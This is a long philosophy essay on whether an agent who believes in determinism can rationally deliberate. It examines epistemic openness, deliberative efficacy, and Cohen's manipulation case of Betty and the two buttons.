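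In a separate dispute, some philosophers follow Isaac Levi's slogan that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, and deny that deliberators can assign any probability to their own choices. Fernandes thinks they can do so coherently, based on how committed they feel or on other evidence, and that this helps them make further plans. For example, Tamsin might warn a friend that she will probably be tired tomorrow while she is still undecided about going to bed. So Fernandes requires only that each option be a serious possibility, meaning that the agent's beliefs do not rule it out.

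An agent who is certain of her choice presents a harder problem for Pereboom. The chess novice knows that he will castle but has not yet decided to. If he is also certain that he will, he fails Pereboom's condition. Pereboom could reply that the novice is trying to understand the move, not deliberating about whether to make it. Kapitan says something similar about a hiker who has already decided to go left but keeps thinking about the advantages of going right. The reply works less well for the novice because, unlike the hiker, he has not yet decided.

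David Velleman denies that ignorance explains why deliberators seem free. As Fernandes describes his view, people have a standing desire to know what they are doing, which inclines them to act as they expect to. If Tamsin's other motives for staying up or going to bed are fairly evenly balanced, believing that she will do either one may be enough to make her do it. Velleman identifies her decision with the belief she forms. She knows that either belief would come true if she formed it, so she can form either without risk of error, even if she has conclusive evidence about which one she will form.

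Fernandes objects that this shows at most that the belief is justified once Tamsin has it. Before she forms it, the fact that it would come true gives her no more reason to believe she will stay up than to believe she will go to bed. Fernandes therefore considers ignorance the more promising explanation, though she does not fully defend it. Both explanations allow an ordinary determinist to regard her options as open. They differ over an agent with conclusive evidence of what it will do, as a program that knew its own code might have. Kapitan accepts the consequence that an omniscient being could not deliberate.

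### Where openness is not enough

The man in van Inwagen's room believes that one of the two doors is locked but doesn't know which. He meets every part of Pereboom's condition of epistemic openness. He is not certain that he will leave by the left-hand door, nor that he won't. Leaving by that door is also consistent with what is settled for him, that one door is locked, because the locked door may be the right-hand one. The same is true of the right-hand door. So if epistemic openness were the only special requirement on rational deliberation, he could deliberate rationally about which door to leave by, but nearly everyone in the debate thinks he cannot.

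Defenders of the epistemic accounts now admit this. Chevarie-Cossette cites explicit concessions by Nelkin in 2011 and by Michael McKenna and Pereboom in 2016, and Pereboom had already written in his 2014 book that the example threatens his openness condition if that condition stands alone. Kapitan never relied on openness alone. He also required deliberators to presume that they would do whichever act they chose, and his own examples show why he needed this second condition. If Nadia had only two flavours to choose from and believed the astrologer, she would think, like the man in the room, that one of her two options was closed, without knowing which. If she can deliberate about what to order and he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, their ignorance does not explain the difference.

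## Must the agent also believe that its deliberation makes a difference?

Nadia believes that she will get whichever flavour she orders, but the man in the room cannot believe that he will get out by whichever door he chooses. Many compatibilists think this is why she can deliberate and he cannot. On their view, a rational deliberator must believe that what she does depends, in the right way, on the outcome of her deliberation. This condition, called deliberative efficacy, answers an ancient argument that deliberation is useless in a world governed by fate.

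### The Idle Argument

In *De Fato* (Rackham's 1942 translation), Cicero gives a version of the Idle Argument about a sick man. Greek philosophers gave the argument that name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

1. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
2. If he is fated not to recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
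3. He is fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that one can make the same argument without the word "fate" by starting from the claim that "he will recover" has been either true from all eternity or false from all eternity.

Chrysippus rejected the first two steps. He allowed that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But other facts are complex. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that Oedipus will be born whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. Nor can Milo wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus thought recovery could also be complex, because "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering".

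The reply must add that one fated event would not happen without the other, as in Chrysippus's examples. A man may be fated both to call a doctor and to get wet that evening, but calling the doctor does nothing to bring on the rain. If a sick man would not recover without a doctor, however, he has a reason to call one, even though both the call and the recovery are fated.

An outcome can be fixed without being fixed whatever the agent decides. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have fixed which shirt a woman will wear tomorrow, but she would wear a different one if she chose it. Tomorrow's sunrise, by contrast, is fixed whatever she decides. A fatalist, in the sense that matters here, thinks that everything people care about is like the sunrise. A determinist need not think this. She can consistently believe both that she will do what the past has determined her to do,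 whatever she decides, and that she would do something else if she decided differently.

(Philosophers also speak of logical fatalism, the view that the future is inevitable because statements about it are already true. Pećnjak and Anić, who think that determinism rules out deliberation, deny that they are fatalists of this kind. On their view, what makes events inevitable is the initial state of the world and the laws of nature.)

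In his complaint, Alexander applies the same reasoning to deliberation itself. The same answer applies, since it may be that a man will call the doctor only because he will first think it over.

Chrysippus's reply did not satisfy Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, who argued against fate differently. According to Cicero, he argued that if everything has antecedent causes, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, he concluded, so not everything happens by fate. Carneades could grant that the sick man's recovery depends on his decision, because he was asking whether the decision itself is in the man's power. His argument is closer to the modern argument that determinism rules out leeway, and showing that deliberation affects what happens does not answer it.

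### Modern versions of the condition

Modern compatibilists ask what a deliberator must believe about her own deliberation. Cohen sets out several proposals, which differ on what depends on what.

- **Kapitan (1996):** The agent must believe that he would do the act if he undertook to do it, and that he would refrain if he undertook not to. Cohen takes "undertaking" to mean something like deciding.
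- **Clarke (1992):** The agent must believe that there are at least two acts such that, if she chose either one, she could do it on the basis of her deliberation.
- **Hilary Bok (1998):** The man in the room cannot deliberate because his deliberation makes no difference to whether one door opens rather than the other.
- **Nelkin (2011):** The agent must believe that her deliberation is the "explanatory nexus" among her alternatives. If she is reading a lunch menu, for example, it must be able to explain why she orders an appetiser rather than a salad.
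- **Pereboom (2014):** The agent must believe that if, as a result of deliberating, she judged it best to do A, then under normal conditions she would do A on the basis of that deliberation. She must believe the same about B.

Kapitan's condition connects the agent's choice to his act, but not his deliberation to his choice. Suppose a man believes that he always chooses on impulse, however long he deliberates, and then does what he chose. He could meet Kapitan's condition even though he thinks his deliberation is useless. Pereboom's condition excludes him because he doesn't believe that he would act on the basis of his deliberation.

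Clarke's wording has a different drawback for a compatibilist. Clarke says that the agent *can* do what she chooses, while Pereboom says only what she *would* do, so a critic may ask whether Clarke's "can" is metaphysical.

Bok and Nelkin are careful to ask why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose the man in the room tries the left-hand door, which happens to be the unlocked one. His deliberation may explain why that door opened rather than staying shut, but not why it opened rather than the right-hand door, which would have stayed shut whatever he decided.

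### The locked door and the wardrobe

To see how Pereboom's condition separates the man in the room from an ordinary determinist, we can apply it to each of them. The man would have to believe two conditionals:

- If he judged it best to leave by the left-hand door, he would leave by it.
- If he judged it best to leave by the right-hand door, he would leave by it.

He believes that one of the doors is locked and impassable. If it is the left-hand door, the conditional about that door is false, because if he judged that door best, he would try the handle and remain in the room. If it is the right-hand door, the other conditional is false. He does not know which is false, but he is committed to thinking that one is, so he cannot rationally believe both, and he fails the condition.

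Suppose a determinist is choosing between a blue shirt and a white one, and believes that the past has ruled out one of them. Suppose also that it has ruled out the white one, by leading her to prefer the blue. It can still be true that if she judged the white shirt best, she would wear it, because it is clean and within reach and she normally wears what she decides on. The past or the laws would have had to be different for her to prefer the white shirt, but nothing would then have stopped her from putting it on. The same reasoning applies if the past has ruled out the blue shirt. As Caruso emphasises, she can therefore believe both conditionals while believing that one of the shirts is ruled out.

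So a lock can stop the man from doing what he has decided to do, whereas determinism closes one of the woman's options through the way she makes up her mind. Taylor's soldier is like the man, because if his superiors really will enforce the order, the order will determine whether he bears arms, whatever he concludes.

Levy describes a case that helps test this explanation. Sally is in a room with two doors, one locked and one unlocked, and doesn't know which is which. She does know that an alien scientist, who predicts human decisions with perfect accuracy, has predicted that she will choose the unlocked door. Levy thinks she can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on the outcome of her deliberation. Pećnjak and Anić quote the case to reject his verdict.

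Like van Inwagen's man, Sally believes that one door is locked without knowing which, but she can expect to get out by whichever door she chooses, and he can't. If Levy is right about her, believing that one of the doors is locked is not enough to prevent deliberation, and the man can't deliberate because he thinks his choice might fail. A defender of the belief-in-ability thesis could reply that Sally believes she can open each door, but this seems true only in the conditional sense of "can", in which the determinist also believes she can wear each shirt.

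Pećnjak and Anić answer that Sally need not deliberate, since she could just grab a door and it would turn out to be the unlocked one. That is right if she only wants to leave. But if one door leads to a garden and the other to a street where a friend is waiting, she may regret grabbing the door she does, even though it will open. If they reply that thinking about it is pointless because the prediction has already settled the matter, they are repeating the Idle Argument.

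### Weakness of will

Efficacy conditions may also require too much self-confidence. Dennett's real opportunities are ones in which deliberation is decisive. Cohen considers a reading on which this means the agent would do whatever she believed she had most reason to do. He imagines a millionaire who is deciding how much of her income to give to charity and thinks she may give less than she should. She seems able to deliberate rationally, although she does not believe her deliberation will be decisive in this sense. Giving too little would be a kind of irrationality, but suspecting that she might does not make her present deliberation irrational.

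Cohen, drawing on work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, suggests a weaker requirement that the millionaire can meet. The agent would have to believe that her action will come from a mechanism moderately responsive to reasons, so that she will at least occasionally do what she has most reason to do.

Pereboom's condition might also permit her to deliberate, because it concerns only what she would do "under normal conditions". If temptation is unusual for her, she can set it aside. But if she has given less than she thought right every year of her adult life, weakness is normal for her and she cannot set it aside.

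Replacing "judged best" with "chose" would help. Chevarie-Cossette proposes this change for another reason, which is that we sometimes have to choose between options when neither is better. If the millionaire chose to give a tenth of her income, she would probably transfer the money. She only doubts that she will choose what she judges best. But the change doesn't help someone whose will may fail after she has chosen. Nielsen's climber might choose to cut off her hand and then stop at the first pain. She does not believe that her choice would be effective, yet she can rationally deliberate about whether to cut off her hand.

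For this reason, Chevarie-Cossette's weaker condition, which he calls Deliberative Non-Inefficacy, seems better. It requires only that an agent not believe that her decision would fail to take effect, even if she doesn't believe that it would succeed. The climber meets this condition, as does James, who assumes but does not firmly believe that the street he chooses will be open. Cate does not meet it if she thinks she will impulsively vote for the first film on the list whatever she decides.

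The man in the room believes that there is one door he would fail to leave by if he decided to, but he doesn't believe this of either the left-hand or the right-hand door in particular. To exclude him, the condition must be read as ruling out the belief that at least one of his possible decisions would fail, even when he doesn't know which.

The requirement is now too strict, because it wrongly implies that someone facing a hundred doors, exactly one of them locked, can't deliberate about which to open if she believes that one of her possible decisions would fail. Compatibilists who use this case against the inconsistency argument can't ignore it here.

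Perhaps efficacy is a matter of degree, and a deliberator need only be confident enough, for each option, that choosing it would work. The woman facing a hundred doors can be 99 per cent confident about each one, while the man can be only 50 per cent confident. How much confidence is enough may depend on what is at stake, since the climber has good reason to deliberate even if she thinks she will probably fail. An ordinary determinist can meet this condition. She may think that all her options but one are closed, but for each shirt she can be almost certain that she would wear it if she chose it.

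### The dean who rewards deliberation

Chevarie-Cossette concludes from the case of the eccentric dean that an agent must believe that her deliberation is effective *in the right way*, not just that it will have some effect. In another version of the case, the dean rewards the philosopher's deliberation with a thousand pounds instead of the job.

Pereboom's condition gives the right result here. The dean will pay her whether she concludes that she should accept the job or refuse it. If she judged it best to accept, she would not accept, because there is no job. So she does not believe the conditionals that Pereboom requires.

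Chevarie-Cossette then changes the example so that the dean asks her to *decide* to accept the job, and will make sure that she gets it if she does. He calls the dean a "fink", a term for something that makes a conditional true or false by interfering just when its "if" part comes true. Here the dean makes "If I decide to accept the job, I will" true, although at present she has no opportunity to accept it. Such cases are therefore a standard objection to the conditional account of "can".

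Such cases are a weaker objection to the efficacy condition, because it is not obvious that the philosopher would be irrational to deliberate if she knew what the dean would do. People can rationally decide to go through an automatic door while it is still shut, since it opens when they walk up to it. Similarly, if she knows that the job will be hers as soon as she decides to accept it, she can weigh the salary against the cost of moving as she would with an ordinary offer. If she doesn't know about the dean's plan, she has no reason to believe the conditional, and she does not meet Pereboom's condition.

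### Jones and his poem

David Widerker argues in *Pereboom’s Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* that Pereboom cannot explain what separates irrational deliberation from the acceptable kind. Philosophy Stack Exchange's *Defending Pereboom's deliberation compatibilism from Widerker's objections* describes one of his thought experiments, in which Jones has agreed to take part in a study. While Jones is asleep, the experimenters arrange his brain so that soon after waking he will have to go through a process in which it seems to him that he is composing a poem. They tell him what they have done, and he believes them.

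Widerker calls composing a poem a "seemingly autonomous" activity, meaning that someone really engaged in it has the impression that she determines how it goes. Jones believes that the experimenters determine what he thinks and writes, so if he is rational he will regard this impression as an illusion. Widerker concludes that Jones is not composing a poem in the standard sense. Widerker thinks deliberation is also seemingly autonomous, so if the experimenters had told Jones that they would force him to deliberate in a certain way, he would not be deliberating in the standard sense either. According to Widerker, then, someone who accepts determinism and what incompatibilists think follows from it can deliberate only in a "seriously compromised" sense.

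The efficacy conditions do not obviously help against this example. They concern what would follow from Jones's judgement, but his difficulty is with where the judgement comes from. He can believe that he would do whatever he judged best without knowing in advance what that will be, so he could meet both of Pereboom's conditions. If he is still not deliberating properly, Pereboom has not explained why. An ordinary determinist also believes that factors outside her control have fixed her thoughts.

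A Philosophy Stack Exchange post tries to defend Pereboom by comparing the mind to a computer running a "deliberative subroutine", and suggests that Jones cannot regard his deliberation as illusory while the subroutine is running. This is not convincing, because Jones could remember halfway through what the experimenters told him. Even if he forgot it, that would not answer Widerker's argument, which concerns what Jones has reason to believe.

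A better reply is that the answer depends on what the experimenters have arranged. Suppose they have arranged for certain lines to come into Jones's mind in a fixed order, as if he were hearing a recording, so that the fourth line would follow even if he found the third clumsy. Then he is wrong to think that he determines how the poem goes. Suppose instead that they have given him a wish to write and a certain taste in words, knowing which poem these will lead him to produce. He tries a word, notices that it doesn't scan, and replaces it for that reason. If it had scanned, he would have kept it. His judgement then does determine how the poem goes, although other people arranged for him to have that judgement.

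An ordinary determinist has good reason to think that her deliberation is responsive in this way. If she had noticed that it was raining, she would have given more weight to the thicker shirt. So her impression that she determines how her deliberation goes is true, unless it includes the further claim that nothing earlier determines her. Kapitan's point about the feeling of freedom applies here, since she could not learn from any experience that nothing earlier determines her.

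This reply adds a requirement to Pereboom's efficacy condition. The agent must believe that her judgement will depend on the reasons she considers, as well as believing, as Pereboom requires, that her act will depend on her judgement. Compatibilists have good grounds to add this, because someone who expected her thoughts to play like a recording could hardly regard herself as working out what to do. A critic may still be uneasy about the responsive version of Jones, because other people chose his poem in advance. Caruso, answering a similar example of Cohen's, holds that even an agent who expects such manipulation can deliberate rationally.

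### Is determined thought something that happens to the thinker?

Pećnjak and Anić would say that neither version of Jones deliberates, and that nobody else does if determinism is true. They define deliberation as an extended process in which the agent weighs incompatible alternatives and eventually chooses one by her own "extra effort". They take this idea from van Inwagen's and Edmund Henden's discussions of cases in which the agent must choose even though the reasons on each side are equally good. Pećnjak and Anić require the agent to control all, or at least a good part, of the mental processes involved.

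They think determinism rules out such control, so they describe an agent in a deterministic world as merely the "arena" in which her thoughts take place, an image they borrow from Velleman. They add that she does no real weighing, because only one outcome is possible.

The past could determine that someone will make an extra effort, so their conclusion also requires the assumption that earlier events do not determine how she controls her thinking. They come close to stating this assumption when they write that nothing is in the subject's hands if a subject must be able to introduce a causal chain. A determinist who thinks of herself as one link in a chain that began before she was born can reject this account of control.

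They also argue that because earlier states and the laws fully explain the outcome, any control the agent has is redundant. But this follows only if those states produced the outcome without her control. If they produced it by causing her to compare the alternatives and correct her mistakes, her control is part of how they produced it, much as calling the doctor is part of how the sick man recovers.

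Determinism also preserves the ordinary difference between undertaking a train of thought and undergoing one. A man undergoes a tune that keeps going round in his head when he wants it to stop. He undertakes the adding up of a bill, because he directs his attention to each figure, notices an error and goes back. If determinism is true, earlier events determined both trains of thought, but his aims and corrections guide only the addition. Pećnjak and Anić can insist that he undergoes both, but "undergoes" then means little more than "is determined to have", and they still need to show that nobody can deliberate if earlier events determine how they do it.

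The claim that weighing needs more than one possible outcome is weaker still. A grocer's scales compare two bags of flour even if the bags' weights allow the scales to tip only one way. Someone comparing two job offers does much more than scales do, but even if she can reach only one conclusion, that doesn't show that she never compared them.

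## Can an agent deliberate if it believes that someone else has fixed its choice?

Jones believed that other people had arranged his thoughts in advance. Cohen argues against deliberation-compatibilism in general using the example of Betty, who has a similar belief and seems to meet every condition that compatibilists have proposed. He argues that she still cannot deliberate rationally, and that the same is true of determinists.

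### Betty and the two buttons

Betty has two buttons in front of her. Pressing the left one gives her $1,000, and pressing the right one gives the money to the charity Oxfam. If she presses both or neither, nobody gets anything. She is in debt and badly wants the money, but she believes that Oxfam would use it to help people far worse off than she is. She knows that she is often but not always selfish.

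She also believes that a team of neuroscientists can alter her brain from a distance and has tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will briefly make her either more selfish, so that she decides to press the left button, or less selfish, so that she decides to press the right one. She does not know which they will do, but they will intervene even if she would have pressed the chosen button anyway.

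Cohen argues that Betty meets the compatibilists' conditions without contradicting herself. She has no belief about which button she will press, and pressing either is consistent with everything she believes, so both options are epistemically open to her. She believes that she would press whichever button she decided to press, as Kapitan requires, because the neuroscientists influence her decision and not the movement of her finger. They do this by changing how selfish she is while she deliberates, so Cohen thinks she can also believe that her deliberation explains why she presses one button rather than the other, as Nelkin requires.

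Pereboom's condition is harder for her to meet. It requires her to believe that, under normal conditions, she would press whichever button, left or right, she judged it best to press. But Cohen stipulates that the neuroscientists do not alter her final judgement, and that what she does will not depend on it. She will keep the money if they make her more selfish and give it away if they make her less selfish, whatever she judges she has most reason to do.

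Cohen replies that Betty knows she may act against her judgement, so she does not think her conditions are normal. Her beliefs about what she would do under normal conditions are then consistent with her beliefs about the neuroscientists. But van Inwagen's man could give the same reply. He could say that under normal conditions, when doors are unlocked, he would leave by whichever door he judged best. If that were enough to meet Pereboom's condition, the condition would no longer explain why he cannot deliberate.

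Cohen also considers a weaker condition that Pereboom suggests, which requires only that Betty believe she *might* do what she judged best under the actual conditions. This doesn't distinguish her from the man in the room either. If "might" means "would, for all she knows", they both meet the condition, since either door may be the unlocked one. If it means that her judgement could lead her to act on it given what the neuroscientists have already chosen, they both fail. If the coin came down for the left button, judging it best to press the right one would not lead her to press it.

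Cohen's other defence compares Betty with Brian, who is supervising a children's party when a friend texts to ask for help moving furniture that evening. Brian thinks he ought to help, but suspects that the party will leave him feeling selfish and that he may not go. He can still deliberate about whether to help. The only notable difference Cohen sees between them is that other people will cause Betty's selfishness. But Brian thinks that his judgement may fail to guide him, whereas Betty is convinced that hers will make no difference to which button she presses.

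Compatibilists therefore have good reason to say that Betty does not meet Pereboom's condition. Nelkin, a compatibilist, thinks that an agent in a similar example cannot deliberate rationally, and Cohen takes her to mean that the agent fails Nelkin's own condition. Caruso thinks the argument may be open to attack at this point, but he grants that Betty meets the conditions consistently.

Cohen could avoid the difficulty by supposing that the neuroscientists affect Betty's judgement as well. If they make her more selfish, she gives her debts more weight, concludes that she should keep the money, and presses the left button for that reason. If she had concluded that she should give it away, she would have pressed the right button. This Betty resembles the version of Jones whose taste in words the experimenters chose, because her act depends on her judgement and her judgement depends on her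 reasons. She meets Pereboom's condition, so compatibilists need to say whether she can deliberate.

### The billiards viewer

Cohen supports his verdict on Betty with a principle drawn from another story. Alex is at home watching a live game of eight-ball billiards. The next player will strike the cue ball either to the left, pocketing the 14 ball, or to the right, pocketing the 7 ball. Alex believes all this and knows he cannot affect the shot. It seems clear that he cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit the 14 ball to go in.

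Cohen generalises from Alex to what he calls the Causal Influence principle. An agent cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit an event if she believes all of the following:

1. Another agent will do one of two things, and will not do both.
2. She cannot causally contribute to that agent's doing either of them.
3. One of the two things is enough, together with the laws of nature, to cause the event.
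4. The other is enough, together with the laws of nature, to cause the event not to happen.

In Betty's case, the event is her pressing the left button. She believes that the neuroscientists will select either the left or the right button, and that she cannot contribute to their selection because they tossed a coin. She also believes that their selection is enough to determine whether she presses the left button. According to the principle, she therefore cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit her pressing the left button. The same goes for the right, so Cohen concludes that she cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press.

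A single example is weak support for such a general principle, and some ordinary decisions seem to be counterexamples. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin to decide whether to send a manager the file of an excellent job candidate or a hopeless one. The manager knows about the coin but not how it landed. She is sure she would offer the excellent candidate a job and reject the hopeless one. She opens the file and starts reading to decide whether to make an offer.

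She has all four beliefs: that the clerk has sent one file or the other, that she had no influence on which, that sending the excellent file was enough to bring about an offer, and that sending the hopeless one was enough to prevent it. The principle implies that she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to make an offer, but she is doing so as she reads.

Cohen might reply that sending the file is not strictly sufficient for an offer, because the manager could misjudge it. But a billiards stroke is also sufficient only if the balls are in the right places and nobody jogs the table, so the principle has to take such circumstances for granted. It would also be odd if the manager's certainty that her judgement would not fail prevented her from using it. The clerk does give the manager reasons, whereas the neuroscientists give Betty none. This difference may matter, but it plays no part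 in the principle.

### From manipulation to determinism

Even if Betty cannot deliberate, her case may not apply to most determinists, who do not believe that neuroscientists are controlling them. To extend the case to them, Cohen varies what Betty believes about how her choice was fixed.

1. **Direct manipulation:** Neuroscientists will alter her selfishness while she deliberates.
2. **Programming:** Long ago, neuroscientists tossed a coin to pick a button, and at the start of her life they programmed her to press it.
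3. **Upbringing:** Her community trained her before she was able to prevent or change the training. It shaped her reasoning in such a way that, in these circumstances, it determines which button she will press.
4. **Plain determinism:** She had a normal upbringing, and the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including how she reasons and what she decides.

In every case, she does not know which button she will press. Cohen argues that whether she can deliberate does not depend on whether the neuroscientists start work a few seconds before her decision or at the beginning of her life. It also does not depend on whether scientists or a community shaped her, or whether anyone did so intentionally. So if she cannot deliberate rationally under direct manipulation, she cannot do so under plain determinism either. Cohen thinks the best explanation for this inability is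 that in all four cases she believes, as every determinist does, that factors beyond her control will causally determine what she does.

Cohen models the argument on Pereboom's argument about moral responsibility, which Buckareff (2025) sets out in detail in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In Pereboom's argument, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists press a button just before he starts deliberating, which makes him reason more selfishly and ensures that he decides to kill her. Pereboom then replaces the manipulation with programming, strict training and finally plain determinism. He argues that Plum is not responsible in the first version and that no two neighbouring versions differ in a way that could make him responsible. Betty's beliefs about herself correspond to what is true of Plum in each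 version, so Cohen thinks the two arguments "stand or fall together".

Cohen's wording of the Causal Influence principle does not cover plain determinism, because it requires the deliberator to believe that another agent settles the matter. He needs the sequence of cases to get from manipulation to determinism. But he also maintains that it makes no difference whether the cause is an agent, so he should be willing to replace "another agent" with "the distant past". The principle would then imply that nobody can rationally deliberate about an act while believing that the distant past, which she cannot affect, was enough to cause or prevent it. That is very nearly deliberation-incompatibilism, so compatibilists have little reason to grant it as a premise.

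### Looking for a difference between the cases

Some philosophers accept the verdict on direct manipulation but look for a relevant difference between two neighbouring cases, which they call a soft-line reply. Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that, in the debate about Plum, such a reply implies that Plum fails some condition on responsibility in some cases but not others. Fischer, for example, thinks that Plum can be responsible even if neuroscientists programmed him from the start. Demetriou also argues, in *The Soft-line Solution*, that Pereboom's argument against compatibilism about responsibility fails.

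A soft-line reply to Betty's case might be that she cannot deliberate if she believes that other people's intentions fixed her choice. Cohen answers by supposing that she believes the neuroscientists are philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no conscious experience. It would be strange if this belief made her able to deliberate. Pereboom makes a similar point about Plum by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. His example is more convincing, because zombies might still have goals and plans of a kind, whereas nobody planned what the machine would do.

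A different soft-line reply is that direct manipulation is more invasive than the other influences. Cohen says he designed the cases to exclude any relevant difference of this sort. Betty believes that the same things would happen in all four cases if conditions were slightly different. To help ensure this, he stipulates that the neuroscientists can raise her selfishness or lower it, but not both.

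The stipulation leaves in place the difference that bears on Pereboom's condition. When Betty believes that she is being directly manipulated, she believes that she will press the same button whatever she judges best. Believing only in determinism gives her no reason to think this, since a determinist can think that she would normally give the money away if she judged that best. This difference doesn't involve anyone's intentions, and it is enough to block the argument from Cohen's original Betty, but not an argument from the revised Betty, whose act does depend on her judgement.

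Buckareff gives another soft-line reply, which concerns responsibility but may also apply to deliberation. He compares Plum's case to one of Christopher Peacocke's, in which a neurophysiologist detects what a man intends to do and produces the nerve impulses that make his body do it. Philosophers widely agree that the man does not act intentionally, because the neurophysiologist decides how his body moves. Buckareff argues that the neuroscientists similarly take over the process by which Plum makes up his mind, so Plum does not really decide to kill White. Determinism alone involves no such takeover. If Betty accepted this account, she would expect the neuroscientists to make her decision for her, which could explain why she can't deliberate about it.

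Buckareff limits his argument to direct manipulation, so Cohen could start from a case of programming instead. The neuroscientists would then have finished their work decades ago, and Betty would guide her own thinking. But they would still have chosen which button she would press without any contribution from her, so according to the Causal Influence principle she could not deliberate rationally. A compatibilist who adopts Buckareff's reply therefore still has to reject the principle.

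### Caruso's hard line

Caruso rejects the principle and takes the hard line that Betty can deliberate rationally in all four cases. He starts with plain determinism, where he thinks she clearly can, and argues that no difference between the cases is large enough to change that conclusion.

He thinks Cohen is wrong to treat Betty like Alex. Nothing Alex decides affects the billiard balls, whereas Betty presses a button because she decides to, even if something else caused her decision. Caruso states the difference as a principle of deliberative causal influence. An agent has the influence that rational deliberation requires only if the causal chain passes through her "agential structures" (roughly, the parts of her psychology that she decides with) and her act results from her decision. To deliberate rationally, she must not believe that she lacks this influence. Unlike Alex, Betty does not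 believe that she lacks it.

Cohen had foreseen this reply. He notes that a compatibilist could add an exception to his principle for events that concern the agent's own decisions. He agrees that the exception would explain why Alex cannot deliberate while allowing that Betty can, but he finds it ad hoc. He does not expect compatibilists to share this intuition and says that breaking the stalemate will take further argument. He does not seem to have published any since. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists no rejoinder to Caruso among the works that cite Cohen's article. The only ones it lists from 2021 onwards are Caruso's article, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* that year, and a 2024 handbook chapter by Chevarie-Cossette on deliberation and scepticism about free will.

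The charge that this exception is ad hoc is weak, because the exception has support apart from the wish to save a theory. Alex cannot deliberate about the 14 ball because his thinking has no effect on it, and this reason does not apply to someone whose thinking helps bring the event about. The case of the manager with the job file also supports the exception, and one need not be a compatibilist to accept that she deliberates. Cohen needs a further argument, since he extends a verdict about a spectator to a participant.

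But Caruso's own principle may be too permissive. It requires the causal chain to pass through Betty's decision, and in Cohen's original story it does, although her judgement about what is best has no effect on what she decides. Someone who believed that she would choose on impulse, regardless of what she concluded, could also satisfy the principle. Caruso also accepts Pereboom's condition, which ought to exclude both Betty and this person, but he has granted that Betty meets it. He would do better to say that the original Betty cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press and that the revised Betty can. Ordinary determinists are like the revised Betty, so conceding that the original Betty cannot deliberate would not weaken his position.

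The revised Betty may still have a reason to distrust her conclusion, one that a determinist lacks. If she decides her debts matter more than Oxfam's work, she may suspect that she would have thought otherwise an hour ago. But that is a doubt about whether she is deliberating well. People who know they are tired or angry have similar doubts and can still deliberate.

### Being the source of one's act

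Cohen thinks there is a deeper explanation of why determinists cannot deliberate rationally. Kant, Taylor and Castañeda had suggested that a deliberator must believe she is the source of what she does. Cohen requires only that she lack the belief that she is not the source of whichever act she performs, so someone who has never thought about the matter meets the requirement. But in Cohen's sense of "source", nobody is the source of an act if factors beyond her control causally determine it. A determinist who understands this believes that she is never the source of her acts, and so fails the requirement.

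This charge differs from van Inwagen's charge of inconsistency. Cohen's counterexample works only if Betty's beliefs are consistent, so he cannot say that she is irrational because they contradict each other. He has to explain what else is wrong with deliberating while believing that one is not the source of one's act.

The requirement might also apply to people who reject determinism. Cohen allows that chance may be as incompatible with being the source of an act as determinism is. If so, nobody could ever be the source of an act, and anyone convinced of this could not deliberate rationally. Cohen says we need not despair, because we would still weigh reasons for acts that are possible as far as we know, and do what we justifiably believe will make the world better. Compatibilists could reply that this is most of what they mean by rational deliberation.

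Caruso distinguishes two senses in which an agent can be the source of her act. She is its source in a weak sense if the act results from her decision through a causal chain that passes through her agential structures. She is its *ultimate* source only if, in addition, conditions beyond her control did not causally determine the act. Caruso thinks deliberation involves only the weak sense, which a determinist can consistently believe applies to her.

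Caruso thinks that ultimate sourcehood matters for basic desert. People deserve blame in this sense if they deserve it just because they knowingly did wrong, not because blaming them would have good effects. He therefore accepts Pereboom's argument that Plum is not responsible, but rejects Cohen's argument that Betty cannot deliberate. He offers this as a brief proposal, not a full account of the difference between the two cases.

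The proposal is plausible because judgements of desert look back at where an act came from. If Betty gives the money to Oxfam, it may well matter to whether she deserves praise that neuroscientists made her less selfish. But while she is deciding, she has to consider how pressing her debts are and how much good Oxfam would do, and the coin toss has no bearing on either. (Sofia Jeppsson, whose position *Why causal facts matter* criticises, goes further. She argues that because manipulated agents have reason to disregard the causes of their acts, other people should disregard them too when judging whether the agents are responsible.)

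Cohen anticipates the suggestion that deliberation requires less control than responsibility does. He objects that, surprisingly, an agent could then rationally deliberate about which act to perform while knowing that it is not up to her which one she performs. He means that she lacks the power to settle which of several possible futures comes about. Some philosophers think she has this power only if she herself, and not merely events within her, causes her decision. Rational deliberation without this power would be surprising if lacking it meant that her decision made no difference, but the revised Betty can believe that she lacks it and still believe that the money will go wherever she decides to send it.

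## Can an agent assume its options are open while believing that they are not?

Compatibilists usually defend the determinist by arguing that her beliefs are consistent. Some philosophers suggest instead that a deliberator need not believe that her options are open, but only assume it while she makes up her mind. If she assumes this without believing it, her beliefs can remain consistent, and perhaps even a leeway sceptic can deliberate rationally.

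### Acting under the idea of freedom

Kant held that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. Part of his reason is that someone who reasons about what to do must regard the conclusion as her own. If she thought that something outside her reason had dictated it, she could not treat it as a judgement. Kant offered this as a claim about how we must think of ourselves, not as proof that we are free. *Freedom and Commitment* (Strawson 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls freedom "a mere idea" whose reality nobody can show from the laws of nature.

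Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, imagines a person who knows that a device implanted in her brain has programmed her every move for the day. The device works through her thoughts rather than by moving her limbs directly. Suppose she decides to spend the morning working, then realises that the device must have made her decide this. She rebels and decides to go shopping, but then realises that the device must have produced the rebellion too. She could go on like this all day without doing anything. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that to do anything, you must ignore the programming and decide "just as if you were free".

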